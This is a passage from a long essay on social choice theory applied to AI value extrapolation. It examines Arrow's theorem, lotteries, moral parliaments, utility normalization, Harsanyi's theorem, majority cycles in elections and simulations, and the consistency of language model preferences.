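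The Unanimity Rule has a second problem, which memory does not solve. Suppose that 2,999 runs rank human extinction last and one ranks it first. Extinction is then unranked against every other future. Nothing ranks above it, so it counts as acceptable. Yudkowsky's proposal guards against this by making it easier for the extrapolated wishes to block an outcome than to promote one, but the Unanimity Rule has no such asymmetry.

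Adler suspects that the rule leaves too much unranked. He suggests that this might justify giving up independence, despite its intuitive appeal, once we see what it implies together with the other conditions. Greaves and Lederman also recommend giving up independence for their problem. They propose looking for a variant of the Kemeny rule that uses the strength of each person's preferences as well as their order.

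### Picking the best future without ranking the rest

An AI that has to bring about one future might seem to need only a winner, which a choice function can select from any list of options, though it may select more than one. Okasha notes that seeking a choice function is a weaker goal than Arrow's, since a ranking determines what to choose from every list but a choice function need not come from a ranking.

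If the list of futures never changed, the AI could select the one with the most Borda points and ignore the order of the others. Problems arise when the list gets shorter, for instance because a future turns out to be physically impossible. Suppose the AI decides between two futures by majority and has chosen A by some method from the circle of A, B and C. It then learns that B is impossible. Two of the three runs rank C above A, so the AI switches to C, although the only change was the loss of a future it had already rejected. The same problem would arise if it had first chosen B or C, because each future in the circle loses to one of the others, and the AI would switch to that one if the third were removed.

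Two consistency conditions would prevent such reversals. If the AI chooses x from a list, it should still choose x when other options are removed. And if it chooses both x and y from a short list, as equally good, then adding options should not make it choose one of them without the other. Together these conditions produce a complete and transitive ranking, in which x ranks at least as high as y if the AI would choose x when only those two were available. The AI then chooses whatever ranks highest on any longer list, and Arrow's theorem applies to the ranking. Arrow first stated independence in terms of choices, requiring that the choice from any list depend only on how individuals rank the options on that list.

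Someone might settle for a weaker form of consistency, which Plott called path independence. With millions of futures to consider, an AI would probably sort them into batches, choose from each batch and then choose among the winners. A procedure is path independent if the final choice does not depend on the batches used. Pairwise majority fails this test in the circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the batches are {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins overall. If they are {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins overall.

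Path independence still requires "better than" to be transitive, at least when it is inferred from choices between two options, and that is enough for Gibbard's result to apply. If anonymity is also required, every run again has a veto, so when two runs disagree about which of two futures is better, the AI has to count both as best.

One procedure that passes keeps every future that at least one run ranks first on the list. Splitting the list into batches doesn't change the result, because a future that a run ranks first on the whole list also ranks first for that run in any batch that contains it. But in the circle this procedure keeps A, B and C, so the AI still needs a way to choose one of them.

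### Drawing a run by lot

The AI could choose by lottery, drawing one run with an equal chance for each and adopting its whole ranking. That ranking would order every pair of options that the Unanimity Rule leaves unranked. It would never reverse one of the rule's verdicts, because any verdict shared by all the runs also holds in the one drawn.

Arrow's conditions hold for the lottery if we apply them to probabilities. The lottery works for any profile, and every draw produces a complete and transitive ranking. If all the runs rank x above y, x is certain to come out above y. In general, the probability that x comes out above y equals the share of runs that rank it higher, so it depends only on how the runs rank those two. Swapping the rankings of two runs leaves every probability the same. In the circle, A has a two-thirds chance of coming out above B, B has the same chance of coming out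 above C, and C has the same chance of coming out above A. These probabilities form a circle, but this causes no contradiction because the ranking from each draw is transitive.

However, the lottery still leaves the AI with a dictator, because the run it draws determines everything. Giving each run an equal chance is fairer than naming one in advance. If all the runs start from Fred, the lottery also wastes nearly all the computation, since the other runs are useful only for showing how far the endpoints differ.

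Nobody can predict which future the AI will pursue. Repeating the draw for each decision would make matters worse. In the example with D, an AI that starts from C might draw run 1 and switch to A, then draw run 2 and switch from A to D. It would again have exchanged C for something that ranks lower in every run. The AI should therefore draw once and keep the result.

The lottery also misses compromises. Suppose half of the runs score A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other half score them at 0, 9 and 10. The AI will pursue A or C, each with probability one half, and never B. By either half's scores, the lottery has an expected value of 5, while B has a value of 9. So if expected scores are the right way to value a gamble, every run ranks B above the lottery, even though the lottery respects weak Pareto for every pair of futures.

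Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, try to keep the benefits of a lottery while still allowing compromise. They imagine someone unsure which moral theory is true consulting an internal parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then use proportional-chances voting, in which each delegate votes for one option and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without the bargaining, this would amount to letting a randomly drawn delegate decide.

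The bargaining works because every vote changes an option's chance of winning. A bloc with 51 per cent can ignore everyone else in an ordinary majority vote, but in the parliament it faces a 49 per cent chance of losing, so it has a reason to look for an option that others will also support.

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives a 40 per cent probability to a theory that counts only human welfare and permits only the pie, which she would enjoy most. She gives 30 per cent to one that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, and permits only the linguine. She gives 10 per cent to one that counts the welfare of all animals and permits only the curry, and 20 per cent to one that forbids pork and permits either of the other dishes. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, which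 few of them would choose first but none strongly opposes.

If each run had a delegate, the delegates for the two halves in the scoring example could agree to vote for B. Each would need to know only that, by its own run's scores, a certain 9 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. This kind of compromise uses strength of preference without comparing it between runs. But the AI would need a precise theory of how the delegates bargain, and Newberry and Ord do not offer one. They describe their proposal as a family of possible solutions.

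Newberry and Ord also admit that an option almost everyone rejects could win the draw. They propose that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide, and that the option with the most votes then be chosen. This removes the risk of an unlucky draw, but when delegates vote on two options at a time, their parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Combining more choices into a single decision reduces the problem, and one decision covering everything would remove it. They consider such a decision hopelessly complex for a person planning a life, but an AI that compares whole futures already faces one.

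The remedy also depends on deceiving the delegates. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not know how the parliament actually decides. This is harder to justify when the delegates represent people with idealized information, because a well-informed majority would realize that it could win without bargaining. The AI could still calculate what the delegates would agree to if they believed the lottery was real, but that agreement would rest on the kind of false belief that extrapolation was meant to correct.

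## Can strength of preference be compared between runs?

Delegates can reach a bargain using only the strength of preference within each run. Sen's way around Arrow's theorem also requires scores that mean the same thing in different runs.

Scores within one run are fairly easy to obtain. In run 1, the person ranks A first, B second and C last. The program can offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise, and adjust the probability until the person finds the two equally good. If that probability is 60 per cent, B lies 60 per cent of the way from C to A, so A, B and C can be scored 10, 6 and 0. As Greaves and Lederman explain, this works for anyone whose preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. These preferences determine the scores except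 for the choice of unit and zero, so comparing units between two runs requires other information.

### Firing rates as a unit

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, thought neuroscience had found a natural unit for strength of preference. He held that the brain encodes preferences as quantities measured in action potentials per second, the rate at which nerve cells fire. Some readers doubted the science, including Kaj Sotala, who thought claims about so complex a system might be "dangerous oversimplifications". Scott Alexander worried that firing rates measure something closer to wanting, when CEV should start from something closer to approving. For example, a smoker can crave a cigarette intensely while approving of going without.

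Wei Dai objected that even if a brain stores its preferences on one particular scale, it would be "morally indefensible" to use that scale to weigh one person against another. Suppose two people make the same choices, including choices between gambles, but one has neurons that fire twice as fast. The faster firing does not show that this person has twice as much at stake. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know how to solve this problem and that it was outside the scope of a post about Arrow's theorem. But the problem does bear on the theorem, because Arrow's result still holds for scores that cannot be compared.

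Another reader, roystgnr, asked what happens once people can modify themselves. Someone could multiply their whole utility function by 100, which would leave their own decisions unchanged but give them many more "votes" in any collective decision. This would work even though runs cannot misreport their preferences, because the firing rates really would be higher. The same thing could happen unintentionally. If reflection leaves the person calm in one run and zealous in another, the zealous run gets more influence over the future, whether or not its reasons are better.

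### Rules that give every run an equal say

A formal rule might supply the unit if no measurement does. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed one for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. It treats each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst option as equally bad. Applied to runs, this rule rescales each run's scores so that all runs have the same range. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of a run's scores from their mean.

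The two rules can favour different futures. In the example below, the person in run 1 divides futures into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while the person in run 2 makes finer distinctions.

| | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 10 | 11 | 10 | 5 | |
| Sum with equal variances | 10 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 6.4 | |

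Both runs have a range of 10, so the range rule leaves the scores unchanged and B comes first. If we instead multiply run 2's scores by about 1.27 to equalize the variances, C comes first.

MacAskill and colleagues think the range rule gives all-or-nothing views far too much influence. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

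They also give two general arguments that equal variance means an "equal say". The first is geometric. A run that scores every future the same doesn't change how a sum ranks the futures, so we can measure a run's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If we plot the scores as a point, with one axis for each future, the straight-line distance to the nearest uniform point is proportional to the square root of the variance. But the argument depends on using straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest gap on any axis, the nearest uniform point is half the range away, and the same reasoning supports Lockhart's rule.

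The second argument, which they find more compelling, uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we do not know how credence will be divided among theories. A slight increase in one theory's share then improves the expected result by that theory's own standards. Theories have an equal say when this improvement is the same size for each theory. They report a proof that only equal variance achieves this.

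In a comment on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky considered a different kind of equality. He imagined trading with a paperclip-maximizing machine, and said he would refuse a deal that gave it a star's worth of paperclips for each small happy being he gained, even if the deal left him better off. He suggested that perhaps their preference scales should be set so that each side affects the same amount of matter. He also imagined an auction in which every party has the same amount of money to spend. Either idea would stop anyone from gaining influence by caring more intensely, but each needs an argument that matter or money is the right thing to equalize.

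Greaves and Lederman object that such rules can deny obvious facts. Kate may care far more than John about flavours of ice cream, yet if flavours are the only options, giving them equal ranges implies that they have the same amount at stake. Including every conceivable option weakens the objection, since it is less obvious that one person's best and worst possible lives differ more than another's. But it also creates a problem for the range rule. If the person in run 1 cares about total welfare, a larger happy population is always better, so there may be no best future to put at the top of the scale. Equal variance can handle many such cases once someone has assigned each option a size.

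The results also depend on which futures are listed. Adding a future E to the example, with a score of −10 in run 1 and 0 in run 2, doubles run 1's range. The range rule then halves run 1's scores, and C overtakes B by 10 to 6. Equal variance, like the Borda count, is sensitive to duplicates unless options have sizes. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, two theories each have a variance of 54, but splitting one option into two equivalent versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2.

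MacAskill and colleagues intend their rule for cases where there is no fact about how two theories compare. They agree with the philosopher Andrew Sepielli that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a decision is minor according to a theory, we should represent it that way. An AI could use the rule on the same terms, but it would be acting without Sen's kind of information and would also have given up independence.

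### Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem

The 2013 post used a theorem about this situation to argue that strength of preference cannot rescue CEV. The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would survive if individuals and society both expressed their preferences as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved that he was right if one more condition holds. The theorem treats each person's unit and zero as arbitrary, and it concerns rules that return combined utilities of the same kind. No such rule can accept every profile, respect unanimity, avoid a dictator, and also meet two further conditions:

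- **Cardinal independence:** the combined utilities for a smaller set of options depend only on people's utilities for the options in that set.
- **Continuity:** sufficiently small changes in people's utilities cause only small changes in the combined utilities.

The impossibility disappears if we drop the continuity axiom. The post's anonymous writer concluded that an AI faces Arrow's problem if it models people with a utility theory that includes this axiom, as expected utility theory does. To avoid the problem, the AI would have to model human preferences accurately "without using a continuity axiom".

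This confuses two conditions that are both called continuity. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory applies to one person's preferences. It requires that if someone ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The procedure that gave B a score of 6 in run 1 relied on this axiom. Schmeidler and Kalai's condition applies to the rule that combines people's utilities. The two conditions must differ, because everyone in Schmeidler and Kalai's framework has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and so already satisfies the axiom, yet their impossibility result doesn't hold until they add continuity as a further requirement. Chichilnisky (1983) also applies continuity to the rule, proving in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* that no continuous rule for such preferences over finitely many choices can both treat everyone alike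 and respect unanimity.

An AI can therefore model people with expected utility theory and still avoid the theorem by using a discontinuous rule. Continuity is a strong requirement when utilities have no meaningful unit. Suppose two runs have exactly opposite scores, so that adding them produces a tie between all futures. The slightest change in either run breaks the tie. Because the combined utilities have no meaningful unit either, a tiny combined preference is no different from a huge one, so that slight change makes the output jump.

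The AI could also give up cardinal independence. Two readers of the post, Qiaochu Yuan and Nisan, pointed out that adding normalized utilities violates this condition, as the arrival of future E showed above. Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if we added everyone's utility functions and ignored scaling. Qiaochu Yuan answered that the theorem does not cover that proposal, because the proposal treats the actual numbers as meaningful. Its problem is instead "utility monsters", beings whose numbers are so large that everyone else's preferences hardly count. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that strengths of preference cannot be compared.

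### Preferences about being someone else

Some philosophers and economists have tried to derive comparisons between people from preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. Agnes may prefer being Agnes and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. Greaves and Lederman call this an extended preference, because it ranks positions within states of the world as well as the states themselves. One person's extended ranking is enough to compare how well off Agnes is in one situation with how well off Brandon is in another. If that person also has preferences between gambles on such positions, the resulting utilities can be used to compare the sizes of gains and losses too.

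Early supporters, including the economist John Harsanyi, claimed that everyone has the same extended preferences, which would settle all comparisons. Greaves and Lederman note that more recent writers have abandoned this claim. Once extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking, so Arrow's problem returns for extended preferences. Utilities derived from gambles do not solve it, because the unit of each person's extended utilities is arbitrary. Dropping completeness does not help much either, because it leads to the vetoes described in their Spinelessness Theorem. The Borda count would produce a ranking, but they think it would defeat the purpose, because anyone willing to rely on positions in a ranking could compare people by positions in their ordinary rankings, without extended preferences.

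For runs, the extended question would be whether it is better to be the person at the end of run 1 and get future A, or the person at the end of run 2 and get future B. Horne's Greenie could answer differently depending on the run. The conservationist would hate to become the eco-terrorist even in a world with more forest, and the eco-terrorist would feel the same about becoming the conservationist. Asking the original Greenie instead would rely on unidealized judgment, which is also the problem with Horne's remedy.

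Another problem is that extended preferences are about how well off someone is, while the AI needs to know how much weight a ranking deserves. The person in run 3 ranks wild nature first without expecting to benefit from it, so the AI can't work out that weight from how pleasant it would be to live as that person.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi is better known in this field for a theorem he published in 1955. Qiaochu Yuan thought it more relevant to CEV than Arrow's and pointed readers to an earlier LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory, and that the combined preference does too. The combined preference must also respect unanimity, meaning that if everyone finds two gambles equally good, they are equally good overall, and if some people prefer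 one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

For example, suppose future X scores 10 in run 1 and 0 in run 2, Y scores 0 and 10, and Z scores 5 in both. An even gamble between X and Y has an expected score of 5 in each run, so it is exactly as good as Z in both runs. By unanimity, the gamble and Z are equally good overall. Since the combined preference satisfies expected utility theory, the gamble's overall value is midway between the values of X and Y, so Z's must be too. Any weighted sum of the scores meets this requirement, but maximin violates it by ranking Z above both X and Y.

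But the argument doesn't determine whether X is better than Y. That depends on the weights, which have no meaning until someone fixes the units of each run's scores. If we triple all of run 1's scores and cut its weight to a third, every comparison stays the same. Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that an AI should add the runs' weighted scores, but it doesn't determine how much run 1 should count against run 2.

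The theorem also covers only a single profile, so the weights may change when people's preferences do. Equal-range and equal-variance sums are both consistent with it. Sen objected that Harsanyi had not properly derived utilitarianism, partly because the theorem had no counterpart covering many profiles. Mongin supplied one in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994). Greaves and Lederman point out that multi-profile versions need a condition similar to independence. If the weights must be the same in every profile and changing one run's unit must make no difference, then only one run can have a nonzero weight, which makes it a dictator.

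In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a paper on aligning AI systems, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite Harsanyi's theorem as their reason for considering only weighted sums of people's utilities. They leave the weights to a designer, and say that who should choose them is a governance question they do not address. Their method also needs units of utility, which it derives from how consistently people choose, by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. If one person picks one option over another 73 per cent of the time and a second person does so 95 per cent of the time, the fitted differences in utility are about 1 and 3. With equal weights, the second person then counts about three times as much on that question.

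Consistency may reflect strong feelings, but it may also reflect care, patience or a simple rule of thumb. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people who were asked the same question again changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time, and some of those changes may have been slips. The method is even less suitable for extrapolated values, because idealized reflection is supposed to remove slips. Strength could not then be inferred from the choices, as with the very reliable annotators in the result by Gölz and others.

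### Grades on a shared scale

People who cannot put a number on the difference between two options may still be able to call each one good or poor. Wulf Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed in 2016 that scientists assess rival theories this way, using the same qualitative grades for every criterion and assigning points to each grade. Boyer-Kassem also starts from shared grades but rejects the points, because the grades have only an order and nothing justifies making "excellent" worth 10 and "very good" 7.

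Boyer-Kassem adapts a result by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy counterparts of Arrow's conditions, including every rule that adds points. He narrows them down by requiring protection against error. If the combined ranking places one theory at least as high as another, exaggerating the grades from a criterion that favours the second should not help the second. No rule can guarantee this for every pair of theories. Only Majority Judgment guarantees it for polarized pairs, where the better a criterion's grade for one theory, the worse its grade for the other. Majority Judgment is a form of median grading that breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median.

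The scores in the circle of three runs could correspond to these grades:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Excellent | Good | Bad |
| Run 2 | Bad | Excellent | Very good |
| Run 3 | Fair | Bad | Excellent |
| Median | Fair | Good | Very good |

C comes first. But suppose the person in run 2 has become generous with praise, so "very good" there means no more than "fair" does in the other runs. C's median then falls to "fair", and B comes first.

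Boyer-Kassem assumes a common scale without deriving it. The assumption is quite safe for one scientist who grades theories on simplicity and accuracy, since the same person applies the grades throughout. It is less safe when Boyer-Kassem combines the grades of a whole community, which is the case that runs resemble. Programmers could define the grades, for example by reserving "good" for futures better than the present world and "bad" for futures worse than an empty one. These definitions would give the runs some shared fixed points. They would not show whether a future slightly better than the present in one run matches one vastly better in another, and finer grades would need more precise definitions.

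### Are runs of one person easier to compare?

Unlike strangers, runs that all start from Fred begin with the same concerns, and reflection may leave many of these unchanged. If Fred dislikes toothache just as much at the end of every run, the program could measure how many days of toothache he would accept in each run to get B instead of C, and use those numbers as scores. This would also defeat roystgnr's trick, since multiplying all of Fred's preferences by 100 would multiply his dislike of toothache too and leave the number of days unchanged.

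The method works only if Fred values a year of his life equally in every run. Suppose he would give up 10 years of his life for A over C in run 1, and 30 years for C over A in run 3. These answers could mean that the future matters three times as much to him in run 3, or that he has come to care a third as much about his own life, as someone devoted to wild nature might.

An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how much the choice of scale can matter. One theory values total welfare and another values average welfare. Suppose we set their scales so that they agree about the value of a benefit in a world with only one person. In a world of 10 billion people, a benefit to one person then counts 10 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the total view determines almost every decision. If we instead make them agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the same benefit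 in a world of 10 billion counts 10⁹⁰ times as much on the average view as on the total view. Fred's runs could easily differ in this way, since in run 1 he cares about total welfare and in run 2 about the quality of each life. If so, the runs' shared starting point would not by itself determine a common unit.

Comparison is easier if the runs are evidence about which futures are better. All the scores then estimate the same quantity, and a run with inflated scores is like a thermometer that reads too high. The program can look for such faults by checking each run against cases where nearly all runs agree. If reflection instead makes a future better for Fred, there may be no common quantity to estimate. Comparison then depends on whether his concerns at different endpoints still have enough in common.

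A program could look for a common unit of preference strength by changing the path of reflection a little at a time. Take two runs in which Fred considers all the same arguments except the last. Most of his concerns should be the same at both endpoints, so the program can use those concerns to match the two runs' units. A series of such steps could convert run 1's unit into run 2's, and a different series could provide a second conversion. If the two series gave very different exchange rates, a common unit would be hard to defend. If they gave similar rates, that would be some evidence for one, although neither series could detect a change that affected all of Fred's concerns equally.

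The rates would not have to match exactly. As in Sen's work on partial comparability, the AI could still choose a future that had the highest total at every rate in the range.

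## How much structure do endpoint rankings have?

Without a shared unit for preference strength, an AI can use only the runs' rankings. It can still follow majorities if they do not form a cycle. Black's theorem and Sen's value restriction identify patterns of rankings that prevent cycles, but whether reflection produces those patterns is an empirical question. Most of the evidence concerns voters, simulated reasoners and language models, so its relevance to runs has to be judged case by case.

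### How often majorities form cycles

Suppose each run is equally likely to end in any ranking without ties. The chance of a cycle among three futures is then 5.6 per cent with three runs and approaches 8.8 per cent as the number of runs grows. With very many runs, the chance that no future beats all the others is about 17.5 per cent for four futures and 49 per cent for ten.

These figures describe an extreme case. If all rankings are equally likely, then for every pair of options, exactly half of all possible runs rank each one above the other, so chance determines which has a majority in the sample, however many runs the AI carries out. But if 55 per cent of the possible paths of reflection lead to A above B, a large sample of runs will almost certainly show a majority for A. With enough runs, cycles due to chance then become very rare, and any cycle that persists comes from the distribution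 of the endpoints.

*On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* studies a similar situation, using samples from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States. The samples rarely contained majority cycles.

Complete elections give much the same result. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found an option that beats every other by majority vote in 99.6 per cent of 538 American elections and 98.7 per cent of 1,070 Scottish ones, but in only 73.6 per cent of 22,309 online polls. The remaining cases are not all cycles, because a tie can also prevent such a winner, and ties are common when few people vote. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025) reports no robust evidence of a majority cycle in surveys covering 253 elections in 59 countries.

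Majority cycles may be rarer in elections than among endpoint rankings, because parties have a reason to seek majority support and political debate often places them on a line from left to right. There is no similar reason for a program that lists possible futures to leave out the ones that would cause a cycle. However, runs that all start from one person have more in common than voters do.

Simulated elections suggest which distributions of endpoints would be hard to aggregate. *Map of Elections* (2024) describes 480 elections with 100 candidates each, generated by many statistical models. In 264 of them, one candidate beat all the others. Hardly any of the elections with completely random rankings had such a candidate, but nearly all did when voters and candidates were random points in a cube, even a 20-dimensional one, and voters preferred the nearest candidates. The leading candidate's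 record was usually weakest when the points lay on a circle or the surface of a sphere.

A likely explanation is that a cube has a middle, where a candidate is fairly close to everyone, while a circle and the surface of a sphere do not. So even if futures differ in many respects, one of them can still win every majority contest when the AI chooses from a limited list. It may matter more whether that list includes a compromise in the middle of the runs' favourites.

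### Agreeing on the question but not the answer

Reflection might make the runs' rankings more similar in structure even if it does not make them agree. List, Luskin and colleagues tested a version of this idea on groups of citizens in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They use "meta-agreement" to mean agreeing on what an issue is about without agreeing on what to do.

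In one of their examples, people discussing electricity come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Some then favour coal and others wind, but all rank the options by distance from their favourite, so the rankings are single-peaked.

The data came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked the options on 13 issues before and after deliberating. For each issue, List and colleagues measured S, the largest share of participants whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. In the circle of three runs, S is two-thirds, because any two of the rankings fit on one line but all three do not. Two-thirds is also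 the lowest possible value for three options without ties. The minimum is one-third for four options and two-fifteenths for five.

| Issues | Options | Mean S before | Mean S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that had received little public attention | 4 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Three on general goals for electricity supply | 4 or 5 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Three that had received much public attention | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

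Across all 13 issues, S rose by 0.10 on average. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half of the New Haven participants discussed tax sharing before the local airport, and half discussed it afterwards. In both groups, S for tax sharing rose mostly or entirely while they were discussing that issue, so the discussion itself probably caused the change.

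Two other results support the idea of meta-agreement. On the issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, S rose by 0.15 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.05 among those who knew less. Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues, so people did not simply come to share a favourite.

However, every issue already had a majority winner before the discussions began, so the study does not show that deliberation can remove a cycle among the leading options. The results for well-known issues are also less encouraging. On the future of the British monarchy, S was 0.65 both before and after the weekend, about the lowest value possible with three options. Years of public argument had apparently not given people a shared way of seeing the question. Among the better-informed half of participants, though, S rose from 0.71 to 0.80.

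Whether the same process would work on runs depends on what further reflection reveals. The three runs in the original circle may agree on every fact about futures A, B and C but have no meta-agreement, because in each run the person thinks the choice is mainly about something different. More information might reveal one central trade-off, as in the electricity example, or it might raise new considerations and make a single line less likely.

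Isolated runs also lack the discussion that took place in the polls. A program could let the simulated people compare conclusions, but this might backfire. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revised their rankings after learning those of others. Deliberation generally brought the rankings closer to single-plateaued, which is like single-peaked except that neighbouring options may tie for first place. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences, whether or not the group had reached meta-agreement.

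### Do simulated reasoners converge?

Philosophers have also built computer models of how people reach reflective equilibrium. DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects* describes a model by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun that alternately revises a set of judgments and a theory meant to account for them. They proved that this process always stops. Human reflection has no such guarantee, and a forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raises the possibility that someone who keeps reviewing old arguments might go on changing conclusions forever.

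*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) uses this model to measure how often reflection reaches the same endpoint. In one example, a person holds three views: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that one must not kill someone to save five others explains the first and third views but contradicts the second. In the model, the person adopts the principle and gives up the second view.

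Someone else might keep the view and look for another principle. The model chooses by scoring every combination of theory and judgments. The fit between theory and judgments makes up 55 per cent of the score, the theory's ability to explain much with few principles makes up 35 per cent, and closeness to the original judgments makes up 10 per cent.

Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each concerning seven sentences, and started the process from two random sets of judgments in each network. Of these 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, meaning that no other combination of theory and judgments scored higher and the theory accounted exactly for the judgments. Of those, 77 per cent led to only one full equilibrium, and the rest led to several because the model chooses at random when two revisions score equally well. In 2,444 networks, both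 starting points led to a single full equilibrium, but the two starting points led to the same one in only 27 per cent of these networks.

Reflection still ruled out most combinations of views. In another 30 networks, Freivogel tried every possible starting point. In a typical network, about 870 of them led to full equilibria, but there were only about 22 different endpoints. Yet in every network, each of the seven sentences was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another.

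A different model produced less convergence. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) simulated ten people who each looked for a rule that matched their intuitions about a series of cases. When an intuition conflicted with the rule, a person could change the rule, make it stricter or looser, ignore the intuition, or postpone the case. If the ten started with different rules, they ended in nearly ten different equilibria on average. They often diverged even if they started with the same rule, and having more intuitions made them diverge more because each one gave them another occasion to change the rule. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they also handled conflicts in similar ways, agreed on which features of a case mattered most, had equally many intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order.

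These simulated people could never reverse a verdict on a case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this assumption to ensure that everyone reached an equilibrium, but it gives early cases a lasting influence that idealized reflection should be able to undo. Freivogel's reasoners consider all the sentences at once and can revise any judgment, so the order of arguments has no effect on them. Real extrapolation might fall between these extremes.

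Neither model produces rankings of futures, so neither shows how often majorities would form cycles. The number of endpoints is a poor guide, because twenty-two endpoints could correspond to rankings that are all single-peaked on one line, which would rule out a cycle of strict majorities, while three can be enough to produce one. The number alone rules out such a cycle only if the runs end in at most two different rankings, because the more common ranking then decides every contest.

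### Language models and consistent rankings

An early attempt at value extrapolation would probably use a language model to simulate the person's reflection. The results could then differ between runs because of the model's inconsistency rather than the person's values.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on choices between two outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles in random sets of three outcomes. If a model chose at random, a quarter of these sets would contain a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

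In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a more demanding test. They wrote three better and three worse versions of 100 of the outcomes, then compared all seven versions of each with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 59 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54 and 74 per cent.

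These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Random outcomes usually differ a lot, so a model can order them consistently even if it has trouble with small differences. The test by Ajayi and colleagues is also strict, since one slight reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. For extrapolation, the improvement from reasoning is encouraging, but the failures suggest that a program should not rely on the order of futures that a run rates as nearly equal.

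The way a program asks for a ranking may also affect the answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied small models from five families. They inferred each model's value preferences from its short answers to everyday moral dilemmas, and then from longer answers that gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it most preferred. The value rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Rankings also differed between long answers of different lengths, though less so between 10 and 20 arguments. Today's leading models are much more capable, so the correlations may now be higher. Even so, a program should try several formats before it treats a difference between two runs as a difference in values.

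The majority ranking across runs can be cyclic even if each run is perfectly consistent, as the circle shows. Transitivity guarantees that A ranks above C only in runs that rank both A above B and B above C. If 60 per cent of runs rank A above B and 60 per cent rank B above C, the two majorities might share only 20 per cent of the runs. The other 80 per cent could all rank C above A. If both majorities were larger than 75 per cent, they would have to share more than half of the runs, so a majority would also rank A above C.

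Transitive rankings make cycles less common. If each run chose between every pair at random, about a quarter of the majority results for three futures would be cyclic, far more than if each run picked a transitive ranking at random.

### How to measure the structure of runs

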